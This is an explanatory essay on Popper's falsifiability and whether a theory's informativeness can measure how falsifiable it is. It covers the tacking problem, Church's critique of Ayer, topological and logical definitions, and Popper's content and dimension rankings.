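# Informativeness and Degrees of Falsifiability: Can a Theory's Content Measure How Falsifiable It Is?

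## What does it mean to call one theory more falsifiable than another?

A theory is falsifiable when some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper used this idea to separate empirical science from everything else. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, first published in German in 1934), he also held that falsifiability comes in degrees, and that the more a theory rules out, the more it tells us about the world and the easier it is to refute. Philosophers, logicians, statisticians and economists have since tried to measure how much a theory tells us and how easy it is to refute, but this has proved difficult.

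### The mark of an empirical theory

Popper arrived at falsifiability by comparing the theories that excited people in Vienna after the First World War. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports that he heard Einstein lecture on relativity and volunteered in one of psychologist Alfred Adler's clinics. Relativity implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which Newtonian physics made very improbable. When Arthur Eddington tested this in 1919, a negative result would have counted against the whole theory. But Popper could think of no human behaviour that would contradict the psychoanalytic theories of Freud and Adler. He was also unimpressed by large numbers of agreeing observations, and remarked in a later lecture that astrologers have a "stupendous mass" of such evidence, drawn from horoscopes and biographies.

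Popper held that experience must be able to refute an empirical theory, though the theory need not be provable. In his example, "It will rain here tomorrow" is empirical because a dry day would refute it, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because no weather could refute it. Popper meant this to separate empirical science from other kinds of discourse, such as metaphysics, and he complained for decades about readers who took it for a test of whether a sentence has any meaning. A statement that nobody can refute may still be meaningful and even useful to science, as Popper thought speculative atomism had been.

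Falsifiability concerns refutation rather than proof because scientific laws are universal claims, which observations can refute but not prove. No number of black ravens proves that all ravens are black, since the claim also covers ravens that nobody has seen or ever will see. One white raven refutes it by ordinary deductive logic: if all ravens are black, this raven is black; it is not black; therefore not all ravens are black. A white raven would also prove the claim that white ravens exist somewhere, at some time, but no search could refute that claim, because there is always somewhere else to look. Popper therefore counted unrestricted existence claims as non-empirical. "There is a family of white ravens in the New York zoo" is falsifiable, however, because it names a place to check.

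### Basic statements and potential falsifiers

To make the idea exact, Popper defined *basic statements*, the reports that can refute a theory. A basic statement reports a particular observable event at a particular place and time. It has the form "there is an X at Y", and other people must be able to test it. The class of all basic statements contains every conceivable report of this form, whether true or false, so many of them contradict each other.

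The book's fourth chapter, *Falsifiability*, gives the formal definition. A theory is falsifiable if it divides the class of all basic statements into two non-empty parts: those that contradict it, which Popper called its *potential falsifiers*, and those that are compatible with it. Popper also said that a theory "forbids" or "prohibits" the event a potential falsifier describes, which is a figure of speech for the same logical relation. Requiring both parts to be non-empty excludes tautologies, such as the rain-or-no-rain forecast, which have no potential falsifiers, and self-contradictions, which are inconsistent with every basic statement.

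The law "All ravens are black" implies that there is a black raven on this fence only when combined with a starting condition, "there is a raven on this fence". A potential falsifier of the law combines that condition with the denial of the prediction, such as "there is a raven on this fence, and it is not black".

Popper also wrote that a theory makes assertions only about its potential falsifiers, namely that they are false, and implies nothing about the truth of the statements it permits. His example is the old law that planets move in circles. Any three sightings of one planet fit some circle (except in the rare case where they fall in a straight line), so three sightings alone never conflict with the law. But if one set of three fits one circle and a second set fits a different one, the six together refute the law. Someone who asserts the law cannot be asserting everything it permits,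 since the permitted reports do not all agree with each other. The law therefore informs us about the world only through what it excludes. Popper said of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say", and much of the later work starts from this line.

All of this concerns the logical form of a theory. Whether scientists should regard a theory as refuted is a separate and messier matter. Popper admitted that one can always save a theory by blaming the instruments, doubting the experimenter or adding an assumption. He held that scientists should reject a theory only when a reproducible effect contradicts it, and he laid down rules against ad hoc rescues. One rule is that a new auxiliary assumption is acceptable only if it raises the theory's degree of falsifiability.

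That rule already goes beyond yes and no, and a mistake by Popper shows why it has to. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz had suggested that bodies shrink slightly in their direction of motion, which would explain why Michelson and Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. In 1934 Popper dismissed this as an assumption without any falsifiable consequences. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later pointed out that it did have some, and Popper accepted the correction in a note. He still thought the assumption was a poor one, but since he could no longer call it unfalsifiable, he objected that it was *less testable* than Einstein's special relativity.

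### Two kinds of content

Popper held that more testable theories have more content, and he distinguished two kinds of content.

The *logical content* of a theory is the class of all statements that follow from it, except tautologies, which follow from everything. Its *empirical content* is the class of its potential falsifiers, the possible observations that would contradict it. A theory with more logical content usually has more empirical content too. For example, "all birds are black" implies everything that "all ravens are black" implies, along with other statements, and more possible sightings would contradict it.

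Adding an untestable claim to a theory can increase its logical content, meaning what follows from it, without increasing its empirical content, meaning the observable events that would falsify it. Suppose "all ravens are black" is combined with the claim that somewhere, at some time, a stone has turned or will turn into gold. The longer theory has more logical content because it implies the claim about the stone, which the original does not. But nobody could ever observe that no stone anywhere turns into gold, so the addition brings no new potential falsifier and the empirical content stays the same. The choice between the two kinds therefore matters to anyone who hopes to measure falsifiability by content. Logical content is easier to define, since it requires only a language and its rules of deduction. Empirical content is closer to what Popper cared about, but it depends on what counts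 as an observable event.

### Three forecasts of a stock index

An example the astronomer William Jefferys published in 1990 shows how little the yes-or-no notion of falsifiability settles. In this slightly altered version, with figures added, a stock index stands at 5,000 and three pundits forecast where it will go over the coming year. The first expects it to end the year between 4,900 and 5,100. The second expects it to end between 4,000 and 6,000, a range ten times as wide. The third says that the market will fluctuate.

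All three forecasts are falsifiable. If the year ends at 5,300, the first pundit is wrong, and if it ends at 6,500, so is the second. The third would be wrong if the index stayed at exactly the same value all year, which is conceivable and which anyone could check. The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish between the forecasts, even though the third is almost certain to come true and so isn't worth paying for.

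A fourth pundit declares that the market will not fluctuate at all. This forecast is also falsifiable, since a single movement of the index would refute it. It allows only one possible course of the index, whereas the third forecast allows every course but one. The third is nearly certain to be right and the fourth nearly certain to be wrong, but asking only whether a forecast is falsifiable does not distinguish them.

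The first two pundits' forecasts differ in *informativeness*, which is how much a theory says and how precisely, whether or not it is true. The first forecast adds two claims to the second, that the index will not end below 4,900 and that it will not end above 5,100. Each added claim could turn out false, and the first forecast is true only if all of its claims are, so it can never be more probable than the second, whatever one believes about markets.

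This is much of what Popper meant when he praised bold or risky theories. But *riskiness* in his sense covers at least two things, informativeness and conceptual novelty. A theory is conceptually novel when it predicts a kind of phenomenon that had no counterpart in any earlier theory. Novelty is much harder to put into a formula, because the existing language may not have words for the new phenomenon, so most attempts at measurement leave it out.

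Riskiness also differs from mere improbability. Suppose a fifth pundit forecasts a year-end value between 9,900 and 10,100. This range is as narrow in points as the first pundit's, but the forecast is far less probable because indexes seldom double in a year. The added improbability comes from what we already believe about markets, not from added precision, and it gives nobody a reason to prefer the forecast.

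*Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice Jeffreys Already Did It*, from Bayesian Spectacles, quotes the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys (a different man from Jefferys) on the value of risky predictions. Very accurate predictions are more likely to turn out wrong, he wrote, but "they tell us much more if they are found right". Even a risky prediction that turns out wrong can be informative. Suppose the index ends the year at 5,120. The first forecast is then false and the second is true, but many people would want to look more closely at the first pundit's method, because it took a real chance and came within twenty points. Refuting the forecast does not show that it was uninformative.

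This is why we need to distinguish falsifiability from truth. On the day the pundit makes the first forecast, a year before the outcome is known, anyone can work out which results would contradict it. True theories have potential falsifiers too, but these are reports of events that never happen. Calling a theory highly falsifiable means that, if it were false, it would be easy to refute compared with other theories. Popper imagined the limiting case of a theory that permits only the events that actually occur. It would be as falsifiable as a true theory can be, yet no experiment would ever refute it.

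### The question, and what a measure would have to do

This raises two questions, whether we can measure how much a theory says and, if so, whether that measure is the theory's degree of falsifiability. It may not be, because a theory can say more without becoming any easier to refute, as the example of the stone that turns into gold showed. A comparison of falsifiability also has to account for which experiments people can actually carry out, and for theories that predict only probabilities. If the first two pundits had offered bell curves instead of firm limits, as Jefferys's originals in effect did, no single closing value would have strictly contradicted either of them.

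A good measure should never rank a theory below one of its own consequences, so the first pundit must score at least as high as the second. It should also let us compare theories when neither follows from the other, and it should not depend on arbitrary choices.

The pundits' forecasts show why the last two requirements matter. The first forecast seems clearly more informative than the third, "the market will fluctuate", but does not imply it, because an index that stood still at 5,000 all year would satisfy the first pundit and refute the third. Logic alone does not rank the two, so ranking them requires something else. The choice of scale can also be arbitrary. The first and fifth pundits give equally narrow ranges in points, but as a percentage of the forecast value, the fifth pundit's range is only about half as wide. Nothing in either forecast settles which measure is right. Popper suspected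 that the two requirements conflict. In one of his 1959 notes, he wrote that any scale that makes all statements comparable must contain an arbitrary element that does not come from logic.

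## Why has falsifiability been hard to formalise?

Measuring how falsifiable a theory is requires an exact rule for whether it is falsifiable at all. Popper's rule, that a theory is falsifiable if some basic statement contradicts it, gives odd results for theories with irrelevant parts, for denials of laws and for statements that mix "for every" with "there is". Many real theories also need further assumptions to make predictions, and the notion of a basic statement is less clear than it looks.

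### Irrelevant additions

Suppose someone combines "all swans are white" with "the Absolute is perfect", a claim about ultimate reality that no observation could support or undermine. A black swan contradicts the first claim, so it contradicts the combination too, and the combination is therefore falsifiable. The same reasoning works for any falsifiable theory and any addition, however irrelevant. Philosophers call this the *tacking problem*. Dale (2022), in *The Model Theory of Falsification*, proved a general version: if a theory is falsifiable, so is every logically stronger theory. (Popper's own rule makes one exception, for additions that make the theory contradict itself.)

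This is awkward for a criterion that is supposed to separate science from metaphysics, since anyone can make a metaphysical doctrine part of a falsifiable theory by attaching it to a claim about swans. The obvious repair is to require every part of a theory to be falsifiable, but logic does not settle what the parts of a theory are. "All swans are white" is equivalent to the following two claims taken together:

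- Either all swans are white, or somewhere, at some time, a stone turns into gold.
- Either all swans are white, or no stone ever turns into gold.

No observation could refute the first of these, because a black swan would not rule out the stone. So even a simple falsifiable law has an unfalsifiable part when divided this way. Fixing this requires a further rule that separates the genuine parts of a theory from the by-products of logic, and Popper did not have one.

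A rule against all unfalsifiable additions would also exclude some useful theories. Economists often represent a person's preferences by numbers, and to do so they assume a technical axiom called separability, which requires a countable set of options that lie suitably between the others. The economist Itzhak Gilboa defended the axiom because it has no empirical content and is needed only to use the mathematics. Dale proved him right in one precise sense, by showing that adding separability to any theory of preference stated in first-order logic (the standard logic of "for every" and "there is") gives it no new refutable consequences. The rule would forbid this addition even though it is harmless.

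### Denials and mixed claims

Observations can refute laws but not unrestricted existence claims, so "all swans are white" is falsifiable but its denial, "some swan is not white", is not. If falsifiability is what makes a claim scientific, the denial of a scientific claim can be unscientific. Popper could accept this, since his criterion was not a test of meaning. But it means that falsifiable statements differ from an ordinary category of statements, which includes the denial of every claim in it.

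*On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (Genin 2022) sets out which logical operations preserve falsifiability, where falsifiable claims are those that enough observation would eventually refute if they were false. Joining claims with "and" preserves falsifiability however many claims there are, but joining them with "or" preserves it only for finitely many. For example, we could refute the claim that bread will stop nourishing us on some day next week by eating bread every day that week and being nourished each time. But we could never refute the claim that bread will stop nourishing us on some day in the future, because it joins claims about infinitely many days with "or".

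Statements that combine "for every" with "there is" cause more trouble. "For every metal there is a temperature at which it melts" sounds like an ordinary scientific law. But to refute it, we would need a metal that stays solid at every temperature, and however far we heat a sample, it might still melt at a higher one. We cannot prove the law either, since there may always be another metal to test. Adding an upper limit makes the law falsifiable. A sample still solid at 4,000°C would refute "Every metal melts below 4,000°C".

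We cannot recognise unfalsifiable claims by their grammar. Dale's counterexample is the claim that certain points are exactly the points of some straight line. This has the form "there is a line such that, for every point...", which starts with an existence claim. But any two of the points determine the line, so a third one that is not on it refutes the claim. When statements combine "there is" with "for every", two of the same form can differ in whether they are falsifiable, because that depends on what follows from them.

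### What counts as an observation

Popper wanted basic statements to be testable themselves, so that science would not rest on reports that nobody may question. At the start of *Falsifiability* he postponed the question of whether basic statements can be falsifiable, and assumed for the time being that they can.

The form he gave them, "there is an X at Y", makes this hard to achieve, because one statement of that form would have to contradict another. For example, the denial of "there is a black raven on this fence now" is "there is no black raven on this fence now", which does not have that form. "There is a white raven on this fence now" does have it, but it does not contradict the first report, since both ravens may be there. In general, the claim that one thing exists does not rule out that another exists. We could get a contradiction by assuming that the fence has room for only one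 bird, but neither report includes that assumption.

Schurz and Dorn (1988), in *Why Popper's Basic Statements are not Falsifiable*, counted this result among the paradoxes of Popper's book. One might respond by allowing "there is no black raven here" as a basic statement. But then "all ravens are black" would by itself imply basic statements such as "there is no white raven on this fence", and Popper held that laws imply observable events only in combination with starting conditions. We can still call "all ravens are black" falsifiable, but the paradox undermines Popper's view that the same criterion also applies to the reports that would refute it.

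The choice of admissible reports also affects which theories are falsifiable. Dale discusses a proposal by the economist Christopher Chambers and colleagues, who pointed out that data often record what happened but not what failed to happen. If only positive records count, finding something that is P refutes "nothing is P", but no record can refute "everything is P". Chambers and colleagues concluded that a theory's empirical content lies only in claims that certain positive facts never occur together. "All swans are white" is not such a claim, because refuting it takes a record that a swan is *not* white.

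Dale objects that this confuses whether any set of facts would refute a theory with whether a particular way of collecting data could reveal those facts. A visitor to a bird sanctuary who is allowed to record only white swans will never refute "all swans are white", but only because the rule excludes any swan that would refute it.

Dale's other example concerns the assumption that a person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A researcher watches an office fridge that contains two cans of different drinks to see which one Ashley takes. If she takes one, she reveals a preference. If she takes neither, she may still choose tomorrow, so no day's observation can refute completeness. Dale's explanation is that "Ashley prefers this can" really means "there is a day on which Ashley shows a preference for this can".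 The assumption is therefore a mixed claim, like the one about metals and melting points, although it looks like a simple universal claim. Dale's explanation seems right, and it shows that the result of applying a definition of falsifiability depends heavily on which relations one has already treated as directly observable.

### Auxiliary assumptions

Few theories in physics contradict an observation report on their own. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to the whole of our knowledge. A theory T implies an observation O only together with auxiliary assumptions A about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. If O does not occur, we can deduce that T and A are not both true, but not which of them is false.

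In the early nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws and gave up the assumption that there was no planet beyond Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also deviated, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, this one near the sun. No such planet existed, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory. The two failed predictions had the same logical form, so astronomers could not have determined by logic alone which assumption to drop.

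Dale makes the point mathematically, using Newtonian mechanics. In its general framework, a particle's acceleration depends on the force acting on it, and the force may depend in any way on the positions and velocities of the particles and on the time. Dale proved that some force law fits any finite set of recorded positions, velocities and accelerations that a smooth motion could produce, so the framework alone excludes no such data. But if we also assume that no force acts on a certain particle, it must move in a straight line. Two sightings fix the line, and any later sighting could refute the assumption.

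Popper answered with rules against ad hoc rescues. Thornton (2007), in *Popper, Basic Statements and the Quine-Duhem Thesis*, thinks this leaves Popper's position unstable. Popper held that scientists accept basic statements by a kind of agreement, because experience alone does not prove them. According to Thornton, this makes the refutation of a theory partly a matter of convention, so Popper should have moved towards Quine's view that we test our beliefs together rather than one by one. A defender of Popper can appeal to his distinction between the logical form of a theory and the decision to regard it as refuted. That protects the definition of falsifiability, but not the claim that a failed test refutes one particular theory.

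A formal definition of falsifiability must either allow or forbid auxiliary assumptions. If it forbids them, the general framework of Newtonian mechanics is unfalsifiable. If it allows any auxiliary assumption, every claim is falsifiable. For example, "the Absolute is perfect" would count as falsifiable because, together with "if the Absolute is perfect, this swan is white", it implies that this swan is white. A useful definition must therefore allow some auxiliary assumptions and exclude others.

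### Criteria of empirical significance

The logical empiricists, philosophers based mainly in Vienna and Berlin between the world wars, had already faced this difficulty. They wanted a criterion of *empirical significance*, a test of whether a statement has any content about the observable world, to separate meaningful statements from meaningless ones. Popper had a different aim but faced much the same logical problem.

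In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the British philosopher A. J. Ayer proposed that a statement is significant if, together with other premises, it implies an observation statement that does not follow from those premises alone. But this criterion counts "the Absolute is perfect" as significant, because combining it with the premise "if the Absolute is perfect, this swan is white" implies that the swan is white, which the premise alone does not. The same argument works for any other statement, so Ayer's criterion excluded nothing.

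Ayer restricted the extra premises in the second edition of 1946. He called a statement *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if, together with observation statements, it implies a further observation statement that they do not imply on their own. A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if, together with other premises, it implies a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not imply on their own, and each of those premises is itself verifiable or true by definition. "If the Absolute is perfect, this swan is white" does not pass this test so easily.

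In 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed in a short review that the new criterion fails as well. Let O1, O2 and O3 be observation statements, none of which implies any of the others, and let S be any statement whatever. Church constructed the following statement, here called D:

(not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S)

1. If O1 is true, the first half of D is false, so the second half must be true, and O3 follows. O1 does not imply O3 by itself, so D is directly verifiable and may serve as a premise.
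2. If S is true, the second half of D is false, so the first half must be true, and O2 follows. S therefore counts as indirectly verifiable, unless D already implies O2 without S.
3. If D does imply O2 without S, then in particular "O3 and not-S" implies O2. Since O3 does not imply O2 by itself, not-S is directly verifiable.

So for any statement, either it or its denial passes the test. Ayer wanted a criterion of meaning, and a statement is meaningful if its denial is meaningful, so the criterion again excluded no statements.

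Others tried to repair the criterion, but critics kept finding ways around the repairs. By 1951 the philosopher Carl Hempel, a leading logical empiricist, had concluded that significance belongs to whole systems of statements and comes in degrees. Many philosophers took these failures to show that the project was hopeless. Church's proof does not apply to Popper's rule, because the rule allows no auxiliary premises, but that also means the rule cannot handle a theory that needs them.

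Lutz (2012), in *Criteria of Empirical Significance*, gives grounds for a more favourable view. Lutz suspected that a criterion proposed by the philosopher David Lewis was equivalent to one that the Polish logician Marian Przełęcki had given in the 1970s. This was correct, and many other criteria proved equivalent or closely related to each other. When people with different aims arrive at the same definition, it is less likely to be arbitrary.

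Lutz also doubts that ordinary intuitions can settle the remaining disputes. He argued that intelligent design is testable in certain circumstances under the definition of testability by Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology. Critics replied that one would not call the doctrine tested in those circumstances, but Lutz thinks the everyday notion of testability is too vague to decide such cases. Following the logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap, he holds that a definition should replace a vague notion with a precise one that serves our purpose. There may then be several good definitions of falsifiability for different purposes.

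### Definitions from topology

In the 1990s the philosopher Kevin Kelly developed an exact treatment of falsifiability using topology, the branch of mathematics that studies limits and closeness. Schulte and Juhl (1996) introduce it in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*. They imagine a scientist who makes observations without end, and they write the results as an infinite sequence of numbers, called a *data stream*. For swans, 1 might stand for "this swan is white" and 0 for "this swan is not white". They identify a hypothesis with the set of data streams on which it is true. "All swans are white" is true only on the stream of all 1s.

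A stream is a *limit point* of a hypothesis if no finite initial part of it refutes the hypothesis. For example, the stream of 1s is a limit point of "not all swans are white", because the next swan may be black however many white ones we have seen. A hypothesis is *closed* if it is true on all its limit points. "All swans are white" is closed, but "not all swans are white" is not, because it is false on the stream of 1s.

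Schulte and Juhl state the main theorem, which Kelly proved: a hypothesis is closed if and only if observation is bound to refute it whenever it is false. If a hypothesis is not closed, it has a limit point on which it is false, and a scientist who receives that stream will never refute it. If it is closed, any stream on which it is false is not a limit point, so some finite part of that stream refutes it.

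This is one exact notion of falsifiability, but not the only reasonable one. A tautology is closed, because it is false on no stream, yet no observation could count against it. So Schulte and Juhl define two more notions. A hypothesis has a *critical test* if at least one finite sequence of observations would refute it, and it is *always falsifiable* if, after any finite sequence of observations, further observations could refute it. Both notions also correspond exactly to topological properties. The three notions classify simple examples differently.

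| Hypothesis | Has a critical test | Observation refutes it whenever it is false | Always falsifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tautology | No | Yes, because it is never false | No |
| All swans are white | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not all swans are white | No | No | No |
| The first swan will be white | Yes | Yes | No |
| No swan is grey, but at least one is black | Yes | No | Yes |
| There are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle | No | No | No |

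The last hypothesis is that physicists will eventually stop discovering new kinds of particle. Yearly reports on whether they have discovered one can never refute this, because the discoveries may still stop, or prove it, because there may always be another.

The hypothesis about grey and black swans has the same structure as a law with an irrelevant existence claim tacked on. Observing a grey swan would refute it, but if all swans are white, it is false and nobody will ever know for certain. The tacking problem therefore affects some exact definitions of falsifiability and not others. "All swans are white, and somewhere a stone turns into gold" has a critical test, since a non-white swan would refute it. But a definition that requires observation to refute a hypothesis whenever it is false excludes this combination, because no observation would refute it if all swans were white and there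 were no such stone.

That stricter requirement excludes the stone, but it also excludes respectable scientific claims. Schulte and Juhl give the example "there are exactly 37 elementary particles". Finding a thirty-eighth would refute the claim, but if there are only 30, physicists could search forever without refuting it.

The treatment is exact partly because it excludes some of the earlier difficulties. Its hypotheses are all about what scientists will observe, so it cannot express "the Absolute is perfect". Schulte and Juhl also assume that any non-white swan will eventually appear in the data. The encoding fixes what counts as an observation, so disputes about basic statements and auxiliary assumptions become disputes about which data streams to use. Genin has extended the theorem to statistical hypotheses, showing that, under weak assumptions, they too are falsifiable exactly when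 they are closed in a suitable topology.

### Definitions from logic

Dale's definition comes from model theory, the part of logic that studies which possible worlds, or *structures*, make a given set of sentences true. It starts from a language whose basic terms describe observable properties and relations. A theory forbids a configuration if no world that the theory allows contains it. Forbidding a configuration means implying a *universal sentence*, one that begins with "for every" and contains no "there is", such as "for every x, x is not both a swan and non-white". Dale therefore calls a theory falsifiable if it implies at least one universal sentence that is not a truth of logic. The definition is close to Popper's idea that a theory is informative about the world through what it forbids, and it works for theories of any complexity.

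A stricter version requires that universal sentences capture the whole theory. Herbert Simon and Guy Groen had earlier proposed that scientific theories should be *finitely and irrevocably testable*. Any world that conflicts with such a theory must have a finite part that already conflicts with it, and once a finite part conflicts with the theory, no later observation may remove the conflict. "Every swan has a mate" is not irrevocably testable, since a swan that seems to have no mate may turn out to have one. Dale proved that, for languages with finitely many basic terms, every finitely and irrevocably testable theory is equivalent to a set of universal sentences.

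The logical definitions divide in much the same way as the topological ones. Under the weaker definition, any strengthening of a falsifiable theory is also falsifiable, but under the stricter one this often fails. For example, if we add "there are infinitely many things" to a theory that consists of universal sentences and has both finite and infinite worlds, the result is no longer falsifiable in the stricter sense, because no finite set of observations could show that the number of things is finite.

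The stricter definition still allows some irrelevant additions. Dale takes a theory that meets the standard of Simon and Groen and adds several unobservable properties and the claim that everything has at least one of them. The observable consequences stay the same, so the longer theory still counts as scientific, although no possible data bear on the addition. For example, "All swans are white, and everything has a soul of one kind or another" would meet the standard if souls are unobservable.

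### What the exact definitions leave open

The yes-or-no notion of falsifiability has precise topological and logical definitions, so it is too strong to say, as some philosophers of science still do, that nobody has properly formalised it. The consequences of these definitions are theorems, and both definitions match Popper's verdicts on the standard examples. But no single definition handles every case as one would like, and given the conflict between the stone and the 37 particles, there may not be one. All of these definitions also presuppose a decision about what is observable, which the mathematics does not supply.

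The stronger complaint is that these criteria do not capture degrees of falsifiability. "All swans are white" and "all birds are white" are both universal sentences and get the same verdict in every column of the table, but the second is easier to refute if false. Dale suggests that a theory becomes more falsifiable, in principle, as it implies more universal sentences. This ranks the claim about birds above the claim about swans, which follows from it. But it does not rank "all swans are white" against "all ravens are black", because each implies universal sentences that the other does not. Counting the sentences does not help, since both claims imply infinitely many.

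Dale's dissertation *Logical Interrogations of Theory and Evidence* (2022) separates two questions that a degree of falsifiability might answer: how much of a theory observations could refute, and how many observations it would take. Answers to the second question draw on measures from learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a conclusion requires. Even the second question can be read in more than one way. "The first swan will be white" can be refuted only by the first observation, while "This particle moves in a straight line" can be refuted by any sighting from the third onwards. None of the yes-or-no definitions of falsifiability determines which of these claims is more falsifiable.

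## How did Popper rank theories by content, and where does the ranking stop?

In chapter 6 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper proposed two ways to compare how falsifiable theories are. The first ranks theory A above theory B if A rules out everything B does and something more. The second compares how many observations it takes to refute each theory. Both give sensible results for simple laws, but neither works well for rivals that contradict each other, such as Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation.

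### Why counting potential falsifiers fails

Popper pictured all possible basic statements as a disc, with a theory's potential falsifiers as a slice. A more falsifiable theory has a wider slice. This suggests we could compare theories by counting their potential falsifiers.

Every falsifiable theory has infinitely many potential falsifiers. If "there is a white raven on this fence" contradicts a theory, so does "there is a white raven on this fence and it is raining in Paris", and we can keep adding clauses forever. Mathematicians compare the sizes of infinite collections by asking whether their members can be paired off one to one. By that standard, any two falsifiable theories have equally many potential falsifiers, just as there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Counting falsifiers this way would make "all birds are white" no more falsifiable than "all swans are white".

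Popper therefore compared the classes by inclusion. He defined one theory as more falsifiable than another if and only if its potential falsifiers include all those of the other theory and at least one more. The claim about birds ranks above the claim about swans because a black swan refutes both, while a black crow refutes only the claim about birds. Two theories with the same potential falsifiers are equally falsifiable. If neither theory's class of potential falsifiers includes the other's, the theories are not comparable.

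Tautologies and untestable claims come at the bottom of this ranking, and self-contradictions come at the top. Popper gave these extremes the degrees 0 and 1, with every empirical theory in between. But the empirical theories form a network with many branching paths from bottom to top. We could number the theories along one path, for example as 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, but the numbers would show only their order on that path.

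A theory's potential falsifiers form an infinite class that nobody can inspect in full, but we can compare theories by deduction. If one theory implies another, any observation that refutes the second also refutes the first. For theories with no untestable parts, ranking by potential falsifiers therefore gives the same result as ranking by which theory implies which.

### Four laws about orbits

Popper illustrated the method with four possible laws about closed orbits. The laws differ in whether they cover all heavenly bodies or only planets, and in whether the orbits are circles or ellipses. A circle is a special case of an ellipse. The table shows which laws each of four invented observations would refute.

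| Observation | All heavenly bodies move in circles | All planets move in circles | All heavenly bodies move in ellipses | All planets move in ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planet on a long ellipse | Refuted | Refuted | Not refuted | Not refuted |
| A comet on a long ellipse | Refuted | Not refuted | Not refuted | Not refuted |
| A planet on an egg-shaped orbit | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
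| A comet on an egg-shaped orbit | Refuted | Not refuted | Refuted | Not refuted |

The law that all heavenly bodies move in circles implies the other three, so it is the most falsifiable. The law that all planets move in ellipses follows from each of the others, so it is the least falsifiable.

A law can rank higher because of its *universality* or its *precision*. A more universal law covers more things, as a law about all heavenly bodies covers more than one about planets. A more precise law allows those things fewer possibilities, as a law requiring circular orbits allows fewer than one requiring elliptical orbits. Popper could therefore derive the scientific aims of general laws and exact laws from the single aim of having theories that are easy to refute.

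The ranking cannot order the two middle laws. "All planets move in circles" is more precise, while "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses" is more universal. A planet on a long ellipse would refute only the first, and a comet on an egg-shaped orbit would refute only the second.

The two laws tie in the table, with two refutations each, but the tie depends on how we sort the observations. If we gave moons their own rows, the law about heavenly bodies would have three refutations and the law about planets would still have two. If we instead divided long ellipses into moderately long and very long ones, the law about planets would have three and the law about heavenly bodies would have two. Inclusion does not depend on the choice of rows, but it does not rank this pair.

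Vignero and Wenmackers (2021) restate Popper's ranking in *Degrees of riskiness, falsifiability, and truthlikeness*. On their version, one theory is more falsifiable than another if every observation that refutes the second also refutes the first, and some observation refutes only the first. Popper's provisional definition used "if and only if", but they treat the condition as sufficient and not necessary, so a further consideration could still rank the two middle laws.

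### Counting the observations needed

Popper's second method, as he proposed it, compares theories by the length of the shortest report that could refute them. It starts from a remark by the physicist and philosopher Philipp Frank that very general principles, such as the conservation of energy, tend to become empty unless a few measurements are enough to establish the state of a system. If a theory needs many measurements before it yields a prediction, any report that refutes it must be long.

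Measuring the length of an observation report requires a unit, and logic does not provide one. For example, we can divide "there is a glass of water here" into "there is a glass containing a fluid here" and "there is water here". Popper did not want to choose one set of basic units for all of science, because scientists keep changing their language. He used units suited to the theories under comparison, such as all reports of the form "this planet was at this position at this time".

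A theory has *dimension* *d* if no set of *d* such reports can contradict it but some set of *d* + 1 can. For orbits, we can ignore the times and plot each sighting as a point on graph paper.

| The points lie on | Equation | Free numbers | Points that can refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A straight line | y = ax + b | 2 | 3 |
| A circle | (x − a)² + (y − b)² = r² | 3 | 4 |
| A conic | Ax² + Bxy + Cy² + Dx + Ey + F = 0 | 5 | 6 |

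Any two points fit a line and, as in the earlier example of circular orbits, any three fit a circle unless they are in a line. A conic is a curve made by slicing a cone, such as a circle, ellipse, parabola or hyperbola. Its equation has six coefficients, but multiplying them all by the same number gives the same curve, so only five are free. These free numbers are the *parameters* of a theory, and Popper held that a theory with fewer of them is more falsifiable.

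The number of parameters does not always determine how many points are needed to refute a theory. Popper also gave ellipses dimension five, because an ellipse has five parameters, and concluded that at least six points are needed to refute the claim that an orbit is an ellipse. But ellipses are convex, so no ellipse passes through four points if one of them lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Four points can therefore be enough. Five is correct for conics in general, because a hyperbola can pass through points arranged like this. Learning theorists later defined a related number, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, directly in terms of which patterns of data a class of hypotheses can fit.

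Popper could use dimension to compare theories that inclusion cannot rank. Neither "this orbit is a circle" nor "this orbit is a parabola" implies the other, because no parabola is a circle. But circles have three parameters and parabolas have four, so the circle claim ranks higher. If inclusion does rank a pair of theories, Popper kept that ranking, since inclusion can distinguish theories that have the same dimension. For example, four sightings of one body can refute either "all heavenly bodies move in circles" or "all planets move in circles", so the two laws have the same dimension, although the first implies the second.

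Dimension also ranks the two middle laws about orbits. Popper assigns dimension three to the claim that all planets move in circles and dimension five to the claim that all heavenly bodies move in ellipses, so the claim about planets is more falsifiable by this measure. But dimension ranks the two laws by ignoring universality, the one respect in which the claim about heavenly bodies is stronger.

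Popper thought this kind of falsifiability had helped Johannes Kepler, the astronomer who discovered that planets move in ellipses. Kepler began with the hypothesis that orbits are circular, and Popper believed he succeeded partly because it was easy to refute. With a more flexible hypothesis, he might have gone on adjusting his calculations without reaching a clear result.

### Simplicity

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so a scientist cannot choose between them from the data alone. The usual advice is to choose the simplest, but some philosophers thought simplicity was only a matter of taste or convenience. The mathematician Hermann Weyl considered a better reason, that it would be an extraordinary coincidence for twenty observations to lie on a straight line unless the law were a straight line. He rejected this argument because it applies equally to any complicated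 curve through the same points.

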